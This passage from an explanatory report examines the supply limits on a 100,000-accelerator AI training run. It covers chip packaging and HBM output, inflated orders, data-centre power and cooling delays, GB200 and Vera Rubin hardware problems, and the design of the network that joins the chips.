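| HBM stacks | 8 per accelerator | 800,000 |
| Memory dies | 12 per stack | 9.6 million |

TSMC says that more than 98% of its packages of this size work, so packaging failures would add only about 2% to each row.

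Packaging is the easiest step to compare with world output, because TSMC has a near monopoly on it. Estimates of TSMC's monthly CoWoS capacity in 2026 range from 106,000 wafers (TrendForce, cited by Tom's Hardware) to more than 130,000 (a report relayed by Asianet Newsable). Some of the difference may arise because one figure is an average for the year and the other is for the end of the year. On the lower estimate, the whole order uses about a tenth of a month's capacity, or three days of production.

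For logic, SemiAnalysis has calculated that a quarter of the 3 nm wafers now going into smartphones would be enough for about 700,000 Rubin GPUs, so 100,000 would need under 4% of the smartphone wafers. All customers outside AI together receive little more than 40% of the 3 nm output, so the order amounts to at most about 1.5% of the total, or between five and six days of production if the calculation covers a year. This estimate does not rely on the assumption about working dies.

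World output of HBM stacks is harder to establish. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, nearly nine times what the example needs. Those stacks were of an older and cheaper kind, and customers may have been buying ahead of new American export controls, so the month can't be treated as typical. As another rough check, Epoch AI's figures imply that the four designers spent about $31 billion on HBM in 2025. Even at an assumed $1,000 a stack, five times the price implied by Samsung's shipments, the example's memory would cost $800 million, or about nine days of that spending.

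The world therefore produces enough parts for a buyer of 100,000 accelerators, and how long the buyer waits depends on its share of TSMC's packaging capacity. A buyer with a 10% share gets its packages in about a month, and one with a 2% share gets them in just over five months. A buyer with no share gets none, however much TSMC produces. Most buyers have a share only indirectly, through Nvidia, which has reserved over 60% of CoWoS capacity, according to Clubic.

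Total output does limit the companies at the front of the queue. A million accelerators of this kind would use slightly more than a month of TSMC's packaging capacity, and Google alone had planned to make 4 million TPUs in 2026. It cut the target to 3 million because it could not get enough packaging slots. TrendForce contrasts Google's delays in securing components with Nvidia's early reservations of wafers, packaging, memory and even the special glass fibre for its circuit boards. When output is plentiful, the queue is short and a late order does little harm.

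Chip manufacturers decide which customers to supply first, and they don't always choose the highest bidder. CNAS reports that TSMC reserves capacity for customers with a long record of steady demand, such as Apple, even at lower prices. Maruccia's *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom* reported in January 2026 that TSMC had refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for additional production. At a groundbreaking ceremony in Arizona on 4 December, the head of AMD told the audience that she would ask TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, for more capacity before she left the stage. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, recalled asking Wei for more as a friend. According to UDN's *科技CEO三天王向台積要產能 凸顯AI訂單需求強勁*, Wei replied that Apple, AMD and Nvidia were his friends too.

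A chip designer can also change which of its chips get made first. When uncertainty over export rules held up sales of the H200 to China in March 2026, Nvidia moved the TSMC capacity it had reserved for that chip to Vera Rubin, for which it had firm orders from OpenAI, Google and others. Those customers may have received chips sooner without any increase in production.

### Why orders are a poor measure of demand

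The queue gives buyers a reason to order more than they need. Suppose three companies need 100,000 accelerators each and expect to receive two thirds of whatever they request. Each asks for 150,000. The supplier receives orders for 450,000, although the companies need only 300,000. A company may also place the same order with two suppliers and cancel whichever is slower. In both cases, the surplus orders disappear at about the time supply catches up, after the manufacturer has paid for the new plant.

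Early in the pandemic, carmakers cancelled chip orders, then found that manufacturers had given their production slots to other customers. The shortage cost the car industry an estimated $210 billion in 2021. According to CNAS, customers of all kinds began ordering twice to be safe, manufacturers expanded to meet the orders, and the manufacturers were left with idle capacity and large losses when the duplicate orders disappeared.

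Today's orders probably include some duplicates. In November 2025 Wei put demand for TSMC's advanced chips at about three times what it could produce, and a year later SK hynix's customers were asking for more than twice the HBM it could supply. Both figures measure requests, and nobody outside the companies can tell how many of those requests buyers would honour. SK hynix asks for deposits partly because they make false orders expensive. It says that even the quantities still under negotiation reflect customers' actual purchasing plans, but those plans can change.

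Honest forecasts can also be wrong. At the end of 2025 TSMC estimated how many tools it would need to buy for 2026. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* (2026) reported that the estimate was 1.5 times as high by the end of the first quarter and 1.9 times as high by July. An equipment maker that planned its production around the first figure could have supplied only about half of what TSMC eventually wanted. Estimates of when the shortage will end have changed too. In April Wei told investors that supply could meet demand in 2027. By June he expected supply to trail demand for several years, according to Financial Express' *AI demand could outstrip chip supply for ‘years’, TSMC CEO warns*.

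A buyer can also cut orders from one supplier by switching to another, even if its demand for computing stays the same. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo claims that Google's parent, Alphabet, is cutting next year's TPU orders at Broadcom in favour of a chip designed with MediaTek, according to finanzen.at's *Alphabet Just Shared Bad News For Broadcom Investors* (2026).

Manufacturers know this, and they expand more cautiously than their orders would warrant. Wei has admitted to being "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real, and has said that careless investment would be a disaster for TSMC. Memory makers have particular reason for caution, because repeated cycles of overbuilding and collapse have reduced the number of significant producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. CNAS finds that TSMC and the major memory companies invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as spending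 on AI was taking off. Because fabs take years to build, that restraint explains much of the shortage of 2026.

SK hynix is still cautious about expanding, even in a boom. It is bringing forward the construction of new factory buildings but will open their clean rooms in stages and install equipment according to demand, 권 and 박 report. This lets it respond faster than it could from an empty site and limits its losses if orders disappear. For a buyer, a completed building therefore does not guarantee more memory. The company also warned that more fabs would not increase supply proportionally, since HBM uses more production resources than ordinary memory. CNAS estimates that HBM needs three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte.

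Some buyers order too few chips because they expect to lack the electricity to run them. Their suppliers then see less demand and expand less, so these buyers may find chips scarce once the electricity arrives. Broadcom tries to allow for customers' lack of readiness when it forecasts its own sales. Tan told analysts in September, "We can ship significantly more" (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*), but he kept the forecast lower because supply was volatile and he doubted that customers would have data centres ready to use all the chips on time.

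## Installing the chips: power, cooling and overheating connections

After delivery, an accelerator needs electricity, cooling and working connections before it can train anything. A GB200 rack, which holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, draws 120 to 132 kilowatts according to TechSpot, so the example's 1,390 racks alone would use 167 to 183 megawatts. Nvidia estimates that about 30% of the power entering data centres does not go to AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the race to rebuild AI data centers* (2026). Cooling uses much of that 30%, and some is lost as electricity travels across a large campus. Including this extra power, the site needs about 240 to 260 megawatts.

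A second method gives a higher figure. Patel and Nishball (2025, *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*) put each GPU's power at 1,200 watts, so 100,000 GPUs need 120 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs account for about 40% of a frontier data centre's power consumption at its peak (Singh, 2026, *Explained*). On that basis, the whole site needs 300 megawatts.

Older data centres can rarely support such racks, because their builders planned for 25 to 40 kilowatts per rack. Experts told the Los Angeles Times that Rubin racks will eventually need around 300 kilowatts, and the industry expects later designs to approach a megawatt. Nvidia's current reference design needs less power, fitting 40,000 Rubin GPUs into 100 megawatts, or 180 kilowatts for every 72 GPUs.

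### How long a site takes to prepare

A site can draw electricity from the public grid or generate its own. Before connecting a large customer to the grid, the utility studies whether its lines can carry the load, and often has to build a substation or new lines. The American think tank IFP wrote in 2024 that permits for new transmission lines and grid connections for new power plants faced ten-year delays in the United States, and recommended generating power on site. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, agrees that the country has enough electricity and that the difficulty is getting it to the data centres.

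Most sites also need transformers to bring high-voltage power down to a voltage their equipment can use. Manufacturers build the largest ones to order, and in recent years buyers have commonly waited two years or more for them.

Generating power on site avoids the wait for new lines, but the best turbines also take years to arrive. According to *The Goal* (Nieboer, 2026), an energy analyst's note from September, a heavy-duty gas turbine ordered then would arrive in 2031. Reciprocating engines (large relatives of a car engine) and fuel cells would arrive much sooner.

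| What the site needs | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New transmission lines in the United States | delays of about 10 years | IFP |
| A large gas plant that also recovers waste heat | up to 80 months to commercial operation | Nieboer |
| Reciprocating engines or fuel cells | often 18 to 24 months | Nieboer |
| A large AI data centre, from empty land to operation | under 2 years | Epoch AI |

Makers of engines, fuel cells and small turbines adapted from aircraft engines can supply about 25 gigawatts a year, over three times the 7.5 gigawatts that data centres add, so Nieboer doesn't regard generating equipment as the main obstacle. The equipment still needs fuel, permits and emissions approvals, and only 5% of the land parcels that enter the approval process ever get power. During training, the accelerators compute and exchange data in step, so the whole cluster's consumption can rise and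 fall within a fraction of a second. The site therefore also needs batteries or other equipment to smooth the swings.

Queues for grid connections overstate demand, much as chip orders do, because a developer can apply at several sites and build at one. One allocation round in Texas required applicants to put up $50,000 per megawatt, and those who withdrew lost 80% of it. A developer that abandoned a 300-megawatt application would lose $12 million, roughly the price of three GB200 racks with their networking and storage. That seems too little to deter many speculative applications.

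### When the chips arrive first

Suppose a developer orders engines and accelerators on 1 January 2027 and already has a place in the chipmaker's schedule. On the previous section's assumptions, the accelerators arrive seven months later, on 1 August. The engines start generating power between July 2028 and January 2029, so the chips sit unused for 11 to 17 months. The developer should order the engines first and time the chip deliveries to match, but developers usually commit to chips years ahead, so a late permit can still leave the chips without power.

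Cloud companies normally buy servers only months before a data centre opens, because stored chips earn nothing and become outdated. Amazon has made exceptions. Internal emails obtained by Business Insider and described by Singh show that it expected about $5 billion of racks with GB300 chips, an improved Blackwell model, in August 2026 and around $3 billion a month after that. Some racks went into warehouses to wait for power. A large cloud company paid $3.1 million for a GB200 rack in 2025. At that price, $5 billion would buy about 1,600 racks, or 116,000 GPUs, which is about as many as in the example's whole cluster. GB300 racks probably cost more, which would lower the number, and Amazon stored only part of the delivery.

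A site often receives its power in stages, and the run need not wait for the last of it. If the example's site has two thirds of its power on the planned day and gets the rest 60 days later, the developer could wait and finish 60 days late. Or it could start with two thirds of the accelerators, complete 40 days' worth of work in those 60 days, and then use the whole cluster. The run would finish only 20 days late. In general:

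**delay = missing share of the accelerators × days until they can run**

This holds only if the full power arrives before the smaller cluster would have finished, utilisation stays the same, and engineers can enlarge the cluster during a run without losing much time.

### The dispute over chips and power

Early in 2026 Elon Musk predicted that the industry would produce more chips than it could switch on "very soon, maybe even later this year", according to the Los Angeles Times. *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*, 卜's summary of a Bloomberg column, reports that Morgan Stanley's analysts have since reached a similar view. They expect American data centre developers' electricity shortfall in 2028 to equal about a third of what that year's chip sales will require. The article also cites the research company Currence, which found that construction had not begun on half of the large data centres announced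 in 2026. Nvidia warned investors that shortages of land, power, buildings or capital could limit its results.

CNAS thinks that chip production replaced electricity as the tightest limit in 2026, and Nieboer agrees. If power were the limit, he would expect GPUs to be piling up in warehouses and owners to be retiring old chips quickly, since new ones do more work per watt. He had seen no sign of GPUs piling up, and customers are renewing contracts for old chips at higher prices than they first paid.

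The Amazon emails weaken the first test, although they don't prove that power is now the general limit. A company that fears a chip shortage has reason to accept racks early, because it could lose its place in the queue if it refuses them. The rental prices are ambiguous too. The price of renting a working H100 covers its electricity and its place in a building, so it would rise in a power shortage as well as in a chip shortage. 卜's article also gives a figure of nearly $350 billion for assets that AI companies own but have not yet put to use. That figure doesn't settle the question either, because it may include unfinished buildings as well as idle chips.

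Much of the disagreement comes from averaging over different places and years. The evidence for late 2026 suggests that chip output still limits the industry as a whole, while power limits a growing number of individual sites. Morgan Stanley's forecast concerns 2028, by which time some of the new factories will be producing chips. At a single site the answer is easier to find:

| Observation at the site | Likely limit |
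|---|---|
| Complete racks wait in storage while electricians work | Power, cooling or the building |
| A hall with power and cooling stands empty | Chips or another rack component |
| The operator removes working GPUs to make room for newer ones | Power |
| The site uses far less electricity than its connection allows, with no racks in storage | Chips |

Measured electricity use is the most useful of these signs, but a site may use little power because its chips are faulty, idle or still being tested. The third sign may become more common, since the energy research company BloombergNEF has suggested that operators replace older chips at existing sites until new sites open.

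### Why dense racks overheat and lose connections

GPUs are packed into dense racks largely so that they can be connected with copper. Over a metre or two, a copper link costs less than an optical one and uses no laser, but its range shrinks as signals get faster. A designer who wants dozens of GPUs to communicate over copper must therefore put them close together. The trade publication DCD reports that a GB200 rack contains two miles of NVLink cabling, divided among 5,000 cables averaging about 64 centimetres each. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, where eight used to be normal, and all their heat comes out of one cabinet.

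NVLink bandwidth per GPU has also risen with each generation, from 160 gigabytes per second in 2016 to 1,800 in the Blackwell generation, according to figures in Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect*. Some of the increase came from adding links, and the rest came from making each link faster, which usually requires the voltage on the wire to change more often.

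Copper carries rapidly changing signals poorly. At high frequencies the current crowds into a thin layer at the surface of the wire, where it meets more resistance, and the insulation absorbs some of the signal's energy. Circuit boards generally lose more over the same distance than good cables do. Every connector adds a small mismatch that reflects part of the signal towards its source. Engineers measure the loss in decibels. Each 10 decibels of loss cuts the power to a tenth, so after 30 decibels a thousandth of the original power reaches the receiver.

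The receiver has to detect which voltage level the sender transmitted. Recent links use four levels instead of two, so each symbol carries two bits, but the levels are closer together. The electrical margin is how far the voltage or timing can stray before the receiver misreads a bit.

Heat reduces that margin in several ways. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.4% per degree Celsius, so a wire that warms by 20 degrees has about 8% more resistance. The transistors that send and receive the signal behave differently when hot. Circuit boards, solder and connectors expand by different amounts, so a contact that passed its test when cold may work only intermittently under load. This helps explain why a rack can pass a short inspection and then fail after hours of training.

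Occasional errors on NVLink connections are normal. Each Blackwell GPU can send 7.2×10^12 bits a second over NVLink. If the receivers misread one bit in 10^15, a full rack working at top speed would have an error about every two seconds. The links carry extra check bits that let the receiver repair small errors. When there are too many to repair, the sender has to send the data again, which takes time. If errors continue, the link may stop briefly to readjust, run at a lower speed or drop out. Even if the GPUs at both ends are working properly, the other GPUs have to wait for them at the next collective operation.

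Tom's Hardware, writing about a reported increase in Rubin's power limit to 2,300 watts, pointed out that the extra power lets the links run faster with adequate signal margins. But all of that power becomes heat, which the cooling system must remove.

### Liquid cooling

Fans cannot easily cool a rack of this kind. In the GB200 design, liquid flows through metal plates pressed against the chips, entering at 45°C and leaving at 65°C. Water absorbs about 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram for each degree of warming, so a 130-kilowatt rack needs roughly 1.6 litres a second. With the same 20°C rise, air cooling would need more than 5 cubic metres a second.

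If a partly blocked filter cuts the coolant flow by a quarter while the rack runs at full power, the liquid warms by 27°C instead of 20°C and leaves at about 72°C. The chips also get hotter, and at a set temperature they slow down to prevent damage. One poorly cooled rack can then delay many others that are working normally.

Liquid cooling also adds pumps, pipes, hoses and couplings. Corrosion or dirt can clog the narrow channels in the plates, trapped air can leave hot spots, and a bad seal can leak onto electronics worth millions of dollars. Technicians must flush the pipes and test them under pressure before connecting the racks. Unfinished cooling can therefore delay a data centre that already has enough electricity.

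### The GB200 racks of 2024 and 2025

Nvidia had hoped to begin shipping GB200s in 2024, but a production error had already delayed them by three months. In November 2024 The Information, citing unnamed Nvidia employees and customers, reported that the GPUs also overheated in the 72-chip racks and that Nvidia had asked suppliers for several changes to the rack. According to DCD, Nvidia's spokesperson would not say whether the design was finished but called such changes "normal and expected". Nvidia had not announced any delay from overheating.

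In January 2025 The Information reported that the first racks delivered had overheated and had faulty connections between chips, and that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had reduced orders, some originally worth $10 billion or more. According to TrendForce's *NVIDIA GB200 Racks Reportedly Overheat, Major Clients Cut Orders* (2025), Microsoft had planned to install at least 50,000 Blackwell chips in Phoenix, but OpenAI asked it for older Hopper chips instead because of the delays. TeckNexus reported that a source at Google disputed part of the story and said the company's orders were going ahead as planned.

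Nvidia's Taiwanese manufacturers confirmed in May 2025 that GB200 server shipments had begun at the end of the first quarter. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating* cites engineers who told the Financial Times that the suppliers had spent several months working on overheating, coolant leaks, software bugs and connection faults. The suppliers had found some of the connection faults in their own tests two or three months earlier and worked with Nvidia to correct them. Few details of the repairs are public. For the later GB300, Nvidia abandoned a new circuit-board layout after two suppliers had trouble installing it. The older layout was easier to produce, but it did not let operators replace a single GPU, as the new one would have.

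GB200 racks shipped months before they were ready for a frontier training run. Constellation Research noted that by mid-2025 customers could rent them from Microsoft, CoreWeave and Google, but in August Patel and Nishball wrote that nobody had yet completed a large training run on them. The copper connections inside the racks remained unreliable even after long tests under load, and operators lacked good tools for finding the faults. Patel and Nishball considered the rollout only slightly slower than those of earlier generations and expected the software to improve considerably by the end of the year. A developer that had planned a major pretraining run and began receiving racks in late March still had no example of a large run completed on them about five months later, so its effective delay was longer than the shipping dates suggest.

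Later tests used more chips. OraCore's *Blackwell's MLPerf sweep shows why training speeds up* describes industry benchmarks on 8,192 Blackwell GPUs, one of which finished in about seven minutes. That run shows that the links can work together at that size, but it was too short to show much about their reliability over three months.

Rubin should be easier to install. SemiAnalysis, Patel's company, expects Rubin production to grow much faster than Blackwell's because the trays that hold the chips contain no cables and Nvidia has learned from its trouble with copper. Nvidia's largest customers needed less time to put Vera Rubin racks into service, which is consistent with that forecast.

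### Vera Rubin's lower bandwidth

In September 2026 Nvidia lowered two of the speeds listed on its Vera Rubin product page without an announcement. IT之家's *英伟达下调 Rubin GPU 系统 HBM 与 NVLink 带宽，网络带宽提升* reported the change on 26 October by comparing the page with a June copy. Archived copies show that Nvidia made the edit between 1 and 11 September, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*.

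| Per Rubin GPU | Earlier figure | Current figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM bandwidth | 22 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | −13% |
| NVLink bandwidth | 3.6 TB/s | 3 TB/s | −17% |
| Bandwidth to other racks | 0.4 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s | +12.5% |

Nvidia has confirmed only the new figures on its page. It has not explained them, so analysts have had to infer the reasons.

An analyst who writes as Irrational Analyst blames signal loss for the 17% cut in NVLink bandwidth. According to Hardwareluxx, he claims that Nvidia could not keep the signal clean at the required 56 gigahertz and had to lower the frequency to 47. That is a 16% reduction, close to the cut in bandwidth. The match makes his explanation plausible but doesn't independently confirm it, because he could have calculated the lower frequency from the published bandwidth.

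The physics also supports him. A connection that loses 30 decibels at 56 gigahertz would lose about 25 decibels at 47 gigahertz if all the loss came from the insulation, where loss rises roughly in proportion to frequency. It would lose about 27.5 decibels if all the loss came from resistance at the surface of the copper, where loss rises with the square root of frequency. The receiver would therefore get between 1.8 and 3 times as much power, a substantial gain for a sixth less bandwidth.

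The HBM cut probably has a different cause. According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink*, the new figure requires each data pin on a memory stack to carry 9.375 gigabits a second, down from about 10.75. The industry standard is 8. IT之家 suggests that the lower requirement lets more memory qualify for Rubin and so raises production. TechRadar supports this view by citing a SemiAnalysis note from before the change, which reported that SK hynix and Samsung were struggling to reach the final target. Samsung did announce shipments at 11.7 gigabits in February, so at least one supplier could make some memory that was fast enough, but this doesn't show that the suppliers could make enough of it.

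Nvidia had also raised its target during development, from 13 terabytes a second in March 2025 to 22 by January 2026. The final figure of 19.2 is below the later target but above the original one.

For pretraining, the cuts matter less than the percentages suggest. Nvidia still lists Rubin's 16-bit speed as 4×10^15 FLOP per second, so 100,000 Rubin GPUs at 35% utilisation would finish the example in about 50 days. If they spent a tenth of that time waiting for NVLink, the slower links would add about a day. Generating attempts for reinforcement learning depends more on memory, and would take about 15% longer wherever memory bandwidth is the only limit. If the lower speeds let Nvidia deliver even a month earlier, most developers would benefit. Rubin's 16-bit speed is also a third below Dean's projection, which reduces the advantage of waiting for new chips. A developer could start the example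 38 days late on Rubin and still finish on time, compared with 55 days under Dean's projection.

### The Kyber rack

Kyber is Nvidia's design for a rack that links 144 GPUs, and Nvidia intended it for the Rubin Ultra chips of 2027. An earlier prototype, shown in 2025, drew 600 kilowatts and needed a second cabinet for power and cooling. The chips sit in vertical trays that plug into a midplane, a large circuit board with many layers. The midplane replaces thousands of cables and saves technicians much of the work of fitting and checking them. But when the board is made, every layer must line up and every connection must carry fast signals cleanly, and a fault deep inside can make the entire board useless.

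SemiAnalysis reported in early July 2026 that Nvidia's Kyber rack had been delayed by more than a year, to 2028, because the midplane was still hard to manufacture. The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* adds that a larger system of eight linked racks would probably also arrive late or in small numbers. Nvidia had considered joining two existing racks instead. Cloud companies objected to the awkward layout and the work of operating it, and Nvidia cancelled the plan, according to SemiAnalysis statements in The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*.

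A spokesperson told Bloomberg by email that Nvidia's "road map is intact", as Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Climbs Over 1%* reported. The statement gives no date for Kyber and would still be true if Nvidia delivered Rubin Ultra chips in 2027 in another rack, though journalists took it as a denial. *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) reports that later in July Nvidia's Huang promised large quantities of Vera Rubin systems without addressing the reported delay.

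Tu (2026) reported in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact on Nvidia's long-term rack* that Taiwanese suppliers expected the delay to have little effect on Nvidia's chip plans or on server production. Wccftech has argued that Nvidia's partners usually fix such faults quickly and that Blackwell reached volume production on time. The history of the GB200 supports the claim about quick fixes better than the claim about on-time production.

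Nvidia has neither confirmed the delay nor given a date that would disprove it, so SemiAnalysis's report is the best available evidence, though it comes from one company. Even if the report is right, developers need not lose a year of training. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, describes the existing Oberon rack as the largest proven rack for Rubin Ultra. A developer could use the new chips in groups of 72 and send more data between racks. The run would start on time but might be slower than planned. Switching to Oberon would be harder for a developer that had built its hall for Kyber, because the power and cooling connections might not fit the older rack.

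### Signs of a late installation

The earliest signs come from the site. Planning files and photographs can show whether construction has started, and permit records can show whether the fuel supply is certain. Oracle's Jupiter project in New Mexico ran into trouble over permits for a gas pipeline, and Oracle later issued a force majeure notice, a formal claim that events beyond its control may excuse late performance. Announced capacity is much weaker evidence. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, has signed contracts for 8.8 gigawatts of data centres, mostly for OpenAI, but has only a small part under construction and none in operation, according to 卜.

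Share prospectuses and contracts can show how seriously the parties take the risk of delay. The London company Nscale disclosed that its $44.6 billion computing contract with Anthropic offers only "limited relief" when suppliers cause a delay. If Nscale delivers late, Anthropic may end the contract without liability. A later amendment or cancellation might show that a particular site is late, but the clause alone doesn't.

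Once racks begin to arrive, a customer's substitutions can show whether it expects delays. OpenAI reportedly asked for Hopper chips in Phoenix, preferring slower machines it could use to faster ones it might have to wait for. Changes to a manufacturer's specifications can also reveal a compromise, but only if someone compares them with old copies. The new Vera Rubin figures were public for at least six weeks before anyone reported them.

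The first delivery is a poor guide to when a cluster will be ready. Dell was supplying GB200 racks to CoreWeave in November 2024, about half a year before cloud customers could generally rent them. A better sign is a completed training run of known size, or electricity use that rises to near the planned level and stays there for weeks. Both signs appear late, and operators seldom publish either while the installation still has problems.

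## Sizing the network that joins the chips

Even when every rack works, the accelerators spend part of each step waiting for data from one another, and a slow network makes the wait longer. If the example run uses a batch of 30 million tokens per step, it has about 1.7 million steps, and an extra second per step would add 19 days. The amount of network traffic depends on how the developer divides the model among the accelerators.

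### Four ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, described earlier, copies of the model process different parts of the batch and combine their gradients at every step. Gradients are the numbers that show how each parameter should change.

The example's model is too large for one accelerator, so the developer also has to split each copy across several. If a copy occupies 128 accelerators, the cluster holds 781 copies, and each processes about 38,400 tokens per step.

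A model is a stack of layers, and each token's data pass through them in order. Tensor parallelism divides every layer across a group of accelerators. Each accelerator holds a slice of the layer's parameters and calculates part of the result. The group must add these parts together before the next calculation can begin, and it does so several times per layer.

Pipeline parallelism gives whole layers to different groups of accelerators, and each group passes its results to the next. This creates little traffic, but the later groups must wait for the first results. To shorten the wait, the developer cuts each copy's share of the batch into microbatches that follow one another through the pipeline. With p groups and m microbatches, the simplest schedule leaves accelerators idle for (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m) of the time. If the training texts are 4,096 tokens long, each copy in the example gets about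 nine texts per step, enough for nine microbatches of one text each. A pipeline of 16 groups would then be idle more than 60% of the time, and a pipeline of two groups 10%. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes a newer schedule that removes the idle time but requires at least 2p − 1 microbatches, or 31 for 16 groups. The example therefore uses two groups of 64 accelerators, each within one rack.

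Expert parallelism is for sparse models, whose layers contain many blocks of parameters called experts. A small router picks one or a few experts for each token. Since different accelerators hold different experts, every accelerator may have to send tokens to every other one and receive the results. *InfinitePOD* (Shou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates that this takes less traffic than tensor parallelism if each token uses fewer experts than there are accelerators in the group. But some experts get more tokens than others, and the accelerators with less work must wait. In the paper's simulation of a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, expert parallelism reached 31.5% utilisation with evenly spread tokens, slightly more than tensor parallelism's 31.2%, but fell to 28.8% at the highest imbalance simulated.

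### What an exchange costs

The copies combine their gradients through an all-reduce, a collective operation in which every member contributes data and receives the sum. In a ring all-reduce, each of n members cuts its data into n pieces. In every round, each member sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers to that piece. After n − 1 rounds, each member holds one piece of the finished sum. The members then pass the finished pieces around the ring for another n − 1 rounds, until everyone has all of them. Each member has sent 2(n − 1) pieces, and each piece is 1/n of the data:

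**data sent per member = 2 × (n − 1)/n × size of the data**

With four members, this comes to six quarters, or 1.5 times the data. With hundreds of members, it is almost twice the data and hardly grows as more join. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that the accelerators cannot reduce this amount by exchanging messages in another order. To add up a single number across n members, the members must send at least n − 1 messages before any of them can have the total, and then the other n − 1 members must each receive it. Switches that do the adding can roughly halve the load on the accelerators.

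The example's gradients take up 4 terabytes, as much as its parameters. Each of the 128 accelerators in a copy holds about 31 gigabytes of them. To exchange these with its counterparts in the other 780 copies, it sends about 62 gigabytes, twice what it holds. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) describes 400-gigabit links, which carry 50 gigabytes a second. At that speed, the exchange takes about 1.25 seconds.

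The step also needs 3.6×10^20 FLOP, which takes the cluster about 4.6 seconds. Much of the exchange can overlap with this computation, because the backward pass starts with the last layer, whose gradients are ready while the accelerators are still working on earlier layers. The table gives the length of the run with as much overlap as possible and with none.

| Link speed per accelerator | Time for the exchange | Run with full overlap | Run with no overlap |
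|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GB/s | 0.6 s | 88 days | 100 days |
| 50 GB/s | 1.25 s | 88 days | 112 days |
| 25 GB/s | 2.5 s | 88 days | 136 days |
| 12.5 GB/s | 5 s | 96 days | 185 days |

At a quarter of the planned speed, the exchange takes longer than the computing, so it determines the length of each step even with perfect overlap. Real runs fall between the two columns because the gradients of the first layers are ready only at the end of the step. A developer who planned for 88 days and finds the run is on track to take 100 should check how well the program overlaps the exchange with the computing before ordering faster links.

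Tensor parallelism creates far more traffic. If the model has 128 layers and represents each token as 36,000 numbers, each accelerator in a group of 64 sends about 1,400 gigabytes per step. Over NVLink, at 900 gigabytes a second in each direction, this takes 1.5 seconds. Over the 50-gigabyte-a-second links, it would take 28 seconds, six times as long as the computation. Traffic between the two pipeline groups is only about 0.04 gigabytes per accelerator. Developers therefore keep tensor groups inside the scale-up network and use the scale-out network for data and pipeline parallelism.

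A larger scale-up network allows larger tensor groups. Shou and colleagues simulated the training of Llama 3.1 405B with groups of any size and with groups of at most eight, the number of GPUs in an H100 server. The limit made almost no difference at 1,024 GPUs, but at 131,072 GPUs it reduced utilisation from 18.5% to 5.5%. It is believable that the limit lowers utilisation on large clusters, but the simulator seems to underestimate utilisation. It gives 26% for groups of eight on 16,384 GPUs, whereas Meta's run reached roughly 40% on a cluster of about that size.

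Group size also affects the chip order. A group of 64 leaves eight GPUs in a rack of 72, which can serve as spares. A developer that wants 100,000 accelerators working on the run then needs about 1,560 racks instead of 1,390. With 1,390 racks, only about 89,000 accelerators would work on the run, and it would take 99 days.

### Network layouts and their optical parts

A switch has a fixed number of ports, so a large network needs several tiers of switches. In the standard design, called a fat tree, each switch in the lowest tier (a leaf switch) connects half its ports to accelerators and half to the tier above, so that all accelerators can send at full speed at once. With 64-port switches, two tiers connect 2,048 accelerators and three tiers connect 65,536. A cluster of 100,000 needs a fourth tier, but 128-port switches with the same speed per port could connect over 500,000 in three tiers.

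Every extra tier needs more switches and more optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back at the ends of each fibre. Patel and Nishball reported in 2024 that cost had kept every company from building full fat trees for its largest GPU clusters. Instead, companies divided the GPUs into islands, with full-speed links inside each island and slower links between islands. An earlier Meta design for up to 32,000 GPUs had eight islands, and the links between them ran at a seventh of the speed of those inside.

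Slow links between islands add little delay if the accelerators combine their gradients in stages. Suppose the example's cluster has four islands, each with 192 copies of the model. The accelerators first add up their gradients within each island, leaving each with 1/192 of the island's sum for its slice of the model, about 0.16 gigabytes. Each accelerator then exchanges this piece with its counterparts in the other islands, and the accelerators within each island share the fully summed pieces. At a seventh of the normal speed, the exchange between islands adds about 0.03 seconds to the 1.25 seconds spent inside the islands. A single ring that ignored the islands would take almost nine seconds if every member had to send at the lower speed.

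Some operators save more by connecting the islands through the data centre's ordinary network, which also carries the training data. The saving shrinks as models grow. For models trained on video, large files also take up bandwidth that the gradients need.

Within an island, Nvidia recommends a rail-optimised design, which connects each of the eight GPUs in an H100 server to a different leaf switch. A GPU can then reach many distant GPUs through a single switch, which speeds up the all-to-all exchanges of expert parallelism. However, the leaf switches may be up to 50 metres away, too far for copper. If the operator puts them in the middle of the rack instead, copper cables can replace 98,304 transceivers in a cluster of about 100,000 GPUs. Copper also fails less often, and a large switch uses about 750 watts with copper, compared with up to 1,500 watts with optics. The manufacturer can test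 these connections before shipping the rack, so technicians have less to do on site.

Distance affects the price of the optics too. According to Patel and Nishball, transceivers that reach between 500 metres and 2 kilometres can cost 2.5 times as much as those that reach 50 metres, and transceivers for longer distances cost at least ten times as much. In 2026, when lasers were scarce, a layout with fewer optical links could also help the developer avoid a delay.

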